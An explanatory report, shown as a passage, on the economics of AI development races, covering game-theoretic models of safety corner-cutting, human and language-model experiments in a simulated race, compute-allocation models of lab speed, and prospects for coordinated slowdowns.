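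Most cases probably lie between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the two failures, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. Two fast racers both avoid failure with probability (1 − p)² + ρp(1 − p). Against a fast rival, going fast is better than going slow if p(1 − ρ) is less than 1/5. A correlation of 0.5 doubles the risk at which restraint becomes dominant, from 20% to 40%. At a correlation of 0.8 or above, no level of risk makes restraint dominant.

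If two racers will go fast anyway, correlation between their failures reduces the chance that at least one of them fails. But it also gives them more reason to go fast. At a risk of 25%, two racers with independent failures both go slow and nothing goes wrong. If their failures coincide, they may both go fast and face a 25% chance of disaster.

### Correlation and early release

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They note that developers now adapt most advanced language systems from a few foundation models, large general-purpose models whose flaws can carry over to every system built from them. They think their analysis also applies to self-driving cars, whose makers rely on similar underlying technology.

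In their model, two firms each decide whether to release a product in the first of two periods, in the second, or never. Each product may be unsafe, and the risks are positively correlated. An unsafe product always causes a catastrophe in the period when it is released, and its maker pays for part of the harm. The maker can then withdraw the product and prevent further harm. A firm that waits can test its product privately. The test never flags a safe product but may miss an unsafe one. A waiting firm also sees what happens to its rival's product if the rival releases first. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half the market when a rival joins later.

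Suppose that a firm with the market to itself earns 100 per period from a safe product and loses 100 from an unsafe one, and that the chance of being unsafe is 55%. (The numbers are illustrative.) A lone firm that releases an untested product in the first period loses 10 on average. If both firms release early, they share the market and the liability, so each loses 5 on average.

Suppose also that testing is perfect, that the two periods matter equally, and that an early firm keeps 73% of the market. A lead is then worth 23 in the second period, the difference between 73 and an even split, but only if both products are safe. If the rival's product is unsafe, the rival will not be in the market, and a firm with a safe product will have the whole market whether or not it was early. Correlation makes it more likely that a firm with a safe product will face a rival that also has one.

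| Correlation | Chance that both products are safe | Expected gain from early release | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4.7 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7.5 | Do what the rival does |
| 1 | 45% | 10.4 | Release early |

The gain must exceed 10 to justify early release if the rival waits, but only 5 if the rival also releases early. At a correlation of 1, early release is dominant, and each firm is 5 worse off than if both had waited and tested. At 0.5 there are two equilibria, and both firms may release early because each fears missing out. Choi and colleagues find that correlation also makes such a race more likely when testing is imperfect, at least where the two periods matter equally and a catastrophe costs a firm as much as a safe product earns.

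### Waiting to see what happens to the rival

Correlation also makes a rival's experience more informative, which gives a firm a reason to wait. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, the chance that they are unsafe is 62%, and testing catches three in four unsafe products. If one firm goes first, it expects to earn 3.7 over the two periods, while a rival that waits and enters only if the first product proves safe expects 10.3. If both wait and rely on their tests, each expects 5.4.

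So neither firm wants to go first, even though together they would earn 14 if one did and only 10.9 if neither did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but it is insufficient only from the firms' point of view. If the two periods matter equally and a catastrophe does enough harm to society, the public is better off when neither firm releases early.

Which problem arises depends on the danger, the tests and the size of the lead. In general, as the danger rises, the firms first release too early, then wait for each other, and finally reach a point where neither would release early even if they decided together. Better tests reduce the value of watching a rival. Once a firm's own test is more informative than its rival's experience, the rival's early release makes the firm more eager to release early too.

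Even with independent risks, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival will fail and leave the market. A failed product harms society, and its maker pays some of the cost, but the rival loses nothing and may become a monopolist. The model is therefore far from a race with shared failure costs. Correlation between the risks encourages haste in this model by making a lead more valuable, and in the two-speed game by removing the extra danger that a second fast racer would add.

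A racer can also learn from a rival's failure only if it survives that failure. In the two-speed game, a racer that waits to see how its fast rival fares will suffer any disaster that occurs, and if none does, it has already lost the prize. Choi and colleagues also assume that two early products cause no more expected harm than one, because each reaches half the customers. That may be right when the harm depends on how many people use the product, but not when a single copy could cause the whole disaster.

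Choi and colleagues favour making AI systems less alike, for instance by giving academic researchers more computing power and data so that they can try different approaches. In the two-speed game, this helps only if it reduces the correlation between the racers' mistakes enough to change what they do. At a risk of 25%, mutual racing is still an equilibrium when the correlation falls from 1 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster for two fast racers rises from 25% to 34%. The correlation has to fall below 0.2 before going slow becomes the better choice whatever the rival does.

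## Who cuts more corners, the leader or the rival behind?

In the two-speed game, the rivals start level and choose only once. In most real races, one side is ahead, and both can wait, learn more and choose again. Stafford and colleagues built their model for this situation.

### Three levels of knowledge

Two states each have a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3. In each period, both states see both levels and then decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to wait or to deploy the technology. A state at level 1 can build only a level-1 version, while a state at level 2 can choose between a level-2 version and a safer level-1 version. If the period ends with no winner and no disaster, each state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level.

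A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. More powerful versions are more likely to win. The chance of disaster is high for the most powerful version a state can build, even at level 1, and low for a version one level below that. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk. If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version takes effect first, and the other matters only if the first achieves nothing. If the versions are equally powerful, a coin toss decides the order.

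President Eisenhower faced a choice of this kind when he let American commanders in Europe respond to a Soviet invasion with nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made a fast response more certain, but he knew it also raised the risk of "something foolish down the chain of command".

A state gets 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if either state causes a disaster. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, e is enmity, which measures how far losing lies along the scale from winning to disaster. In the two-speed game, e is 1/3 because losing (0) lies a third of the way from winning alone (10) to a disaster (−20).

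Enmity in this sense depends on what a state expects to happen if its rival wins, as well as on how much it dislikes the rival. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

### Why a laggard gives up or gambles

The table gives a set of illustrative probabilities that satisfy the model's assumptions.

| Deployment | Wins | Achieves nothing | Causes a disaster |
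|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 version by a state at level 2 | 19% | 80% | 1% |
| Level-2 version by a state at level 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Level-1 version by a state at level 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% |

Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other, the laggard, is at level 1. If the laggard keeps deploying until it either wins or causes a disaster, and its rival does nothing in the meantime, the two outcomes are equally likely and the laggard's expected payoff is −0.5. If waiting means certain defeat, the laggard's payoff from waiting is −e, where e is its enmity, so deploying is worthwhile only if e is above 0.5.

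A less capable laggard has less reason to gamble. Suppose its version won only 2% of the time and still caused a disaster 10% of the time. Of the gambles that ended in either a win or a disaster, five out of six would be disasters. The laggard would then gamble only if enmity were above 0.83. At any lower enmity it would give up, or at least wait until it knew more.

Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat if they might be caught, and those far behind accept that they have lost. A runner who is only somewhat behind can still win, but only by cutting corners.

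### How the leader responds

A laggard that waits may still avoid defeat by catching up first. Its chance of catching up depends on what the leader does. Suppose that enmity is 0.6 and that each state has a 5% chance of moving up a level in each period. In the next table, each state keeps to one policy for as long as the gap lasts. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the level-1 version, which is then the safer of their two options. The first number in each cell is the leader's expected payoff and the second is the laggard's.

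| Leader's policy | Laggard waits | Laggard deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −0.16, −0.47 | −0.62, −0.49 |
| Deploy the safer version | −0.08, −0.58 | −0.39, −0.55 |
| Deploy the most powerful version | −0.24, −0.67 | −0.36, −0.64 |

If the leader waits, the laggard narrowly prefers to wait too, because it has almost an even chance of catching up before the leader reaches level 3. But the leader does better by deploying the safer version, which often wins and rarely goes wrong. The laggard will then probably lose before it can catch up, so it gambles instead of waiting.

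Once the laggard gambles, it may cause a disaster or win at any moment. The leader therefore switches to the most powerful version, which gives it the best chance of ending the race first, although it would have preferred the safer version if the laggard had waited. The laggard still gambles after the leader switches, so this is the equilibrium. Both states are worse off than if both had waited.

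The race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster if the leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits. That chance rises to 24% when the laggard gambles and to 28% when the leader responds. In the end, the leader is more likely than the laggard to cause the disaster because the leader's version takes effect first, with a 10% risk in each period. The laggard's version matters only if the leader's achieves nothing, which happens 60% of the time.

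A leader doesn't always respond this way. Stafford and colleagues find that the leader sometimes stays with the safer version and sometimes moves to the most powerful one, depending on the probabilities.

### When catching up makes the race safer

Once the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy the level-1 version with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 10%, and that version is also more likely to win. Two tied states can both settle on this version, which lowers the chance that their race ends in disaster from 28% to about 4%. In this example, the leader also gains slightly when its rival catches up, as its expected payoff rises from −0.36 to −0.33, so it may have a reason to share what it knows.

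At lower enmity, the laggard's progress no longer makes the race safer. If e is 0.3, the laggard doesn't start deploying until it has caught up. The chance of disaster then rises when the gap closes, though in this example only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

At very low enmity, neither state takes any risk. Two tied states that both wait for level 3 are equally likely to win, so each has an expected payoff of −e/2. A state that instead deploys the safer version has a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster before it wins, so its expected payoff is −0.05. Waiting is therefore better if e is 0.1 or less.

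Stafford and colleagues prove a general version of this pattern. It depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a level-1 deployment ends the race, whether by victory or disaster. When this product is small, nobody deploys early. A tie is more dangerous than a gap at middling values, but less dangerous at high ones. The proof requires the safer version to carry little risk, the most powerful version to carry a moderate risk, and knowledge to grow either slowly enough or fast enough. Their numerical calculations suggest that a tie is also safer at high enmity in many cases that don't meet these conditions.

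So other countries might make a dangerous race safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader so much that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues advise caution about both. A laggard too weak to gamble becomes more reckless as it starts to catch up, so help that closes only part of the gap could make the race more dangerous. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

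### How far the result reaches

When the model has several equilibria, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest chance of disaster. In the example above, two tied states could also both deploy the level-2 version, each because the other does. The chance of disaster would then be 24% instead of 4%, and catching up would make the race only slightly safer.

The analysis also covers only equilibria in which both states follow the same rule, neither chooses at random, and each bases its choice only on current levels of knowledge. A state therefore cannot punish its rival for past recklessness or reward it for restraint. The main model has two states, but the results also hold with more. With three, a race between two leaders and one laggard can be safer than a three-way tie or a race with a single leader.

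Knowledge grows at a fixed rate and costs nothing, so a laggard cannot try to catch up by spending more on research. A leader also cannot end the race just by getting far enough ahead. If it could, Stafford and colleagues would expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where the laggard is about to give up. The same model also implies that making the most powerful version safer can raise overall risk, because a state may then deploy it sooner.

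The result still holds if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. A laggard desperate to win still gambles, but the leader no longer needs to hurry to prevent its rival's accident. An experiment with private risks can therefore test the argument about the laggard, but not whether the leader hurries to prevent its rival's accident.

### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran such a test online with paid volunteers. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed it. Each person played the head of a technology company and raced against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more tokens that round, whatever the rival did.

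The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

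Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 tokens each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Even at the higher risks, a player could exploit an opponent who always chose Safe by choosing Unsafe once, then choosing Safe from then on to stay half a step ahead and win with very little risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. They also expected a person's taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. To measure it, they had each person pick one of six gambles before the race, from a certain payment to a large but uncertain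 one, but these picks did not predict Unsafe choices.

People responded to the risk far less than theory suggests they should. In an evolutionary model reported in *Humans Are More Diverse*, players mostly copy whatever strategy earns the most, and unsafe choices fall from about 98% of play at a maximum risk of 60% to about 2% at 90%.

The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The clearest pattern in them was that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high if the rival had just chosen it.

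The evidence on falling behind is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those in front were slightly more likely to choose it again.

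The two explanations are also hard to separate. A player falls behind only by choosing Safe while the rival chooses Unsafe, so a player who seems desperate may be retaliating. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causal. The experiment therefore shows that one player's unsafe choices tend to go with the other's, but it only modestly supports the idea that the player behind takes more risks.

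### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported results from seven language models that each played this game against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each language model chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. The other columns show how much a statistical model relied on the rival's last move and the gap between the players to predict the next choice.

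| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight on rival's last move | Weight on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's next choice, barely helped predict the model's. The figure of 43% for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Its rival, another copy of the model, did the same, so the rival's last move only indicated which version of the game they were playing.

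The study also tested two of the models in races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and last-place players 50%. According to the study, this is because choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so the players in front tend to be those already taking more risks. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position unless the prompt gave it a character.

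It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension mainly on an eighth model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The models' choices also depended on the wording of the prompt. Telling a model that its executive was very cautious or very bold changed its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because these effects are so large, the results are weak evidence of how an AI system would act if it made such decisions for a real company.

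### When one player's failure costs everyone

In both of these studies, a setback harms only the player who took the risk. The studies therefore test how people respond to competitive pressure, including falling behind, but cannot show whether fear of a shared disaster makes people take fewer risks.

Other experiments do include a shared loss, although they are not races. Howard Kunreuther, co-author of the airline example, tested a similar game with Silvasi and other colleagues in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games* (2009). They paired 520 people, most of them undergraduates, for ten rounds at a time. Each player could pay for protection or take a chance, and if one player suffered a loss, the other was certain to suffer it too. Both would have done better if both had paid, but each gained on average by not paying.

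People paid for protection in this game much less often than they cooperated in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs were certain. Part of the reason was that when only one player had paid, the other was less likely to start paying in return if, by luck, no loss had followed.

Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026), in *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, put 280 students in Hamburg into groups of four. In each round a player could spend 5 tokens on prevention. If nobody paid, there was a 50% chance that all four would lose 20 tokens each, and each player who paid cut that chance by 10 percentage points. Each payment therefore saved the player who made it 2 tokens on average and the group 8. Because each payment removed the same amount of risk whatever the others did, the game was a prisoner's dilemma in every round, like the race with additive losses.

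Players paid 59% of the time, and the rate stayed fairly steady. In a second version, paying reduced the size of the loss instead of its probability, with the same average benefit, and players paid only 38% of the time. In a third version, the loss was smaller but certain, and they paid 26% of the time. Cooperation declined over time in both the second and third versions.

Kunreuther and colleagues found the most cooperation when outcomes were certain, whereas Köke and colleagues found the least cooperation in that case. The games differ in several ways, including the number of players, so the results need not conflict. But they rule out the claim that people are always careless, or always careful, when a shared loss is a matter of chance. The 59% version is the closest to a race in which a failure harms both sides, since a careful racer makes a disaster less likely rather than less severe.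 However, a player who refused to pay saved only 5 tokens, while a racer who refuses to slow down may win the whole prize.

Köke and colleagues also found that after a loss, players who had not paid were more likely to start paying, while players who had paid were more likely to stop, as if their money had been wasted. When no loss occurred, both kinds of player tended to carry on as before. Safe outcomes thus encouraged careless players to stay careless, and a reckless racer whose first accident would be a terminal disaster sees only safe outcomes until then.

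## How much haste comes from the prize and how much from harm to others?

A racer that speeds up improves its chance of taking the prize from its rival. It also raises the rival's risk of disaster, which it ignores because the rival bears that risk. Economists call this ignored risk an externality, and this report calls it the hazard externality. Both the contest for the prize and the hazard externality make racers go faster than they would if they chose their speeds together.

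The two-speed game gives a first idea of how much each contributes. If the racers always split the prize evenly, whatever their speeds, going fast would add risk and gain nothing, so neither would do it. Suppose instead that the faster racer still takes the whole prize, but a racer that causes a disaster must bear its rival's loss of 20 as well as its own. Against a slow rival, going fast is then worth 10 − 50p, which beats going slow only if the risk is below 10%, instead of 16.7%. So the prize alone is enough to make a racer hurry when the risk is below 10%, but between 10% and 16.7% a racer hurries only if it also doesn't have to bear its rival's loss.

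### What a month of delay is worth

In that game, speed is useful only for beating the rival, and a racer learns nothing by going slowly. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, drops both simplifications in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three AI laboratories compete during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses one share for capability research for the whole period, and customers get the rest.

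A lab that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50% to 25% finishes in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is short because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and because compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute at each stage.

Safety knowledge grows steadily with time and reduces the danger at every later stage. The hazard rate at any moment is

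hazard rate = (danger of the current capability + danger of the current advance) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A year of safety research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the hazard at a given capability and pace to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

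A slower lab reaches each stage with more safety knowledge, which lowers risk, but spends longer there, which raises it. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month. At full speed, the extra knowledge lowers H by about 0.11 and the extra exposure raises it by about 0.03, so the value of a month is about 0.083, or 8.3%. A one-month delay would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. If labs learned nothing about safety over time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

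### Why a lab refuses a delay that all three would accept

If nobody causes a catastrophe, each lab gets a guaranteed payoff, and one of them also wins a prize three times as large. A lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. Labs also prefer to receive their payoff sooner, and each month of waiting reduces its value to them by 0.25%.

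If all three labs delay by a month together, their chances of winning stay the same and they lose only that 0.25%. The delay is therefore worthwhile for them if a month is worth more than 0.25%.

A lab that delays alone also falls behind. Its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 31.7%, which lowers its expected payoff by about 2.5% and brings its total loss to 2.75%. Because it causes only a third of the industry's hazard, its delay removes only a third as much danger. It will therefore delay only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

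Gan then removes each force in turn. Without the contest, a lottery decides who gets the prize. Without the hazard externality, each lab counts the full hazard from its own research instead of a third of it. Under a common rule, all three labs use the research share that maximises their combined payoff.

| Situation | Value of a month needed to justify delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
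|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing without the hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Racing without the contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Giving research 0.06% of compute is close to a pause at first. The labs still finish because their compute grows nearly 3,000-fold over the 69 months. If a common rule could delay the labs by at most a year, the best rule would give research 7.7% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

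### Dividing the blame

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under the common rule. Removing the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including its gain in the contest, were three times as large.

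Gan also repeats the calculation for a world where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe.

| | Higher danger | Lower danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe when racing | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if the contest goes first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest, if the hazard externality goes first | 39% | 20% |
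| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Competition for the prize accounts for more of the haste than harm to others does at the higher level of danger, but for less of it, on average, at the lower level. When racing is less dangerous, a month of delay removes less hazard, so weaker competition is enough to explain why labs refuse to wait.

These percentages are weaker evidence about real labs than they look. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that share. The 18 months are therefore an input, while the 69 months are a result. This method attributes to the contest any haste that the other forces cannot explain, which would include, for example, any haste that arises in real labs because each thinks it is the safest.

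### Where the numbers come from and where they fail

The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group offered these figures "for the sake of example" and guessed that government limits on each company's risk could reduce the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that 40% as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to work out how quickly safety knowledge grows, so Gan's estimate of the value of delay depends largely on one group's judgement. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the growth of compute are also assumptions.

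The calibration fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Each month at a given stage is then so dangerous that moving through the stage faster has a safety benefit of its own, and no strength of contest makes labs settle on a 50% research share. If the contest keeps its original strength, labs put as much compute as they can into research.

It also breaks down if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because discounting and the hazard externality are then enough to push labs past the 50% share without any contest. When the contest is removed first, its share of the gap falls from 69% at a 25% chance of catastrophe to 35% at 15%, and reaches zero at about 11.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. A longer takeoff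 affects the result less. If full speed takes 36 months, the common rule takes 84 months, and the contest's average share is 69%.

The model is also limited by fixing each lab's research share. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last three months, but a lab in the model cannot hurry at first and slow down later. AI Futures Project similarly objects that real rules of this kind add most of their extra time while AI is still fairly weak, when time is least valuable. A more flexible rule might achieve the same safety in less than 69 months.

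The common rule is also best only for the labs. The hazard externality in this model includes the harm that labs do to each other, but not the harm to everyone else or the benefits to customers. Choi and colleagues show that, in the simpler case of a single firm, the firm's interests match the public's only when the ratio of harm to others to the firm's own liability equals the ratio of consumer benefit to profit. For a catastrophe that kills many people, no realistic liability would come close to meeting this condition, so the public would probably want more caution than the labs' joint interest supports.

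### If only one lab slows down

If one lab alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals cut their shares only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the labs would achieve if all three followed the rule. The other two labs still cause most of the hazard and compete with each other for the prize.

The rivals slow down a little because the restrained lab has almost no chance of winning. Each rival then has nearly an even chance, which makes a month's lead slightly less valuable to it. Under the model's payoff formula, the restrained lab's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. A voluntary agreement to follow the common rule would also fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again unless its rivals could see this and respond in time.

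If one of three labs shows a little restraint, the others slow down only when the prize is more than three times the guaranteed payoff. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

Restraint has better prospects in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Bueno de Mesquita also thinks AI companies have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since common limits would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

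### Audits without a speed limit

President Trump and the heads of Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. In December the companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

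In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race. A lab that delays alone still falls just as far behind its rivals and removes only a third of the industry's hazard, so it still requires 8.3% to accept a month's delay.

Audits could still make the race safer if they led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further, but the labs would respond by raising their capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, the most they could then use. They would speed up because slowing down reduces the risk by less when labs do more safety research. If the labs kept the 25% safety share and also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

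Gan does not model how well auditors detect problems, or what happens if an audit stops a dangerous release. The result therefore concerns the incentive to hurry. An accord that does not change this incentive could still prevent some accidents.

### If labs published their capability findings

A lab would have much less reason to hurry if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All three would then work from the same knowledge. A discovery by one would speed up the others just as much, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear.

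The hazard externality would disappear as well. When labs keep their findings private, a lab that speeds up gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the hazard it adds. With shared findings, research that would have brought its own finish forward by a month brings everyone's forward by a third of a month, so the lab's benefit shrinks to a third while the hazard it adds stays the same. Each lab then weighs danger against delay as the three would together, which Gan describes as each lab bearing all the hazard its research adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being required to.

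Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start until then, so part of the contest returns. A lab that keeps some research private also has a reason to speed up again. Published findings reach foreign rivals too, which the model leaves out. The result also assumes that labs publish, but a lab that hid a discovery while its rivals published theirs would gain a lead.

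AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of the same idea. Companies would have to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25%, for safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for it alone but share the benefits with its competitors, so regulators would not need to judge which research was really about safety. However, companies might keep their most advanced methods out of the published experiments, making the safety research less relevant. Companies would also still be racing one another if they published only their safety findings.

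### More racers

More competitors usually make each one hurry more. In a patent race where a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, speeding up by 10% raises the firm's chance by about 5% if it has one equal rival (from 50% to 52.4%) and by about 9% if it has nine (from 10% to 10.9%). The proportional gain is larger with nine rivals because together they start with a larger share of the total chance of winning, which leaves the firm more to take from them.

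Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, the firms keep racing even though each expects a net loss from achieving AGI, as in Tan's "suicide region". In UChicago News, Dziuda gives the same reason as Tan, which is that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it stayed out of the race.

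When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. It also becomes safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

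In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed pool, so the question is different. The answer depends on how the industry's hazard grows with the number of labs. In the main version, the total hazard at a given research share stays the same however many labs there are, so each new lab reduces the part of that hazard that every other lab takes into account. In the alternative, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard, as it would if the labs had separate accidents.

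| Labs | Value of a month needed to justify delay, total hazard fixed | Research share | Chance of catastrophe | Value needed if each lab adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% | 8.0% |

If the total hazard is fixed, adding a fourth lab makes every lab race as hard as possible. If each lab adds its own hazard, a fourth lab makes the others slightly less eager to race, because the part of the hazard that each lab takes into account no longer shrinks and the prize becomes a smaller part of what the labs have at stake. The chance of catastrophe still rises with each added lab, up to the five Gan tested, because the extra source of accidents outweighs the slower pace.

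## Can rivals slow down without an enforceable agreement?

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination should be hard if every firm wants it.

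The companies have since gone further. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, and the other company heads who backed his call did so within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

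A binding contract between the companies to slow down might be illegal. Felstead explains that US antitrust law usually prohibits agreements between competitors to limit output. Verification and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help prove that the companies had an agreement. A company that slows down by itself runs little legal risk, so it matters whether companies would hold back without a contract if each expected the others to do the same.

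The racers in the two-speed game and the labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* choose only once, so they cannot slow down in response to a rival slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, firms can watch each other and respond.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever, and the risk at any moment depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both have stopped, a disaster can no longer happen, and they keep earning from what they have built.

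Suppose that the rival has already stopped. If a firm earns π a year and its discount rate is r, stopping now is worth π/r. If it continues for a short time dt instead, its profit rises by a fraction a × dt, where a is the rate at which its own progress raises profit. But it also loses everything with probability λ × dt, where λ is the hazard rate. The value of its position therefore changes by

(π/r) × (a − λ) × dt

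The firm should continue while a is greater than the hazard λ and stop once λ reaches a. The discount rate does not affect this choice, because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

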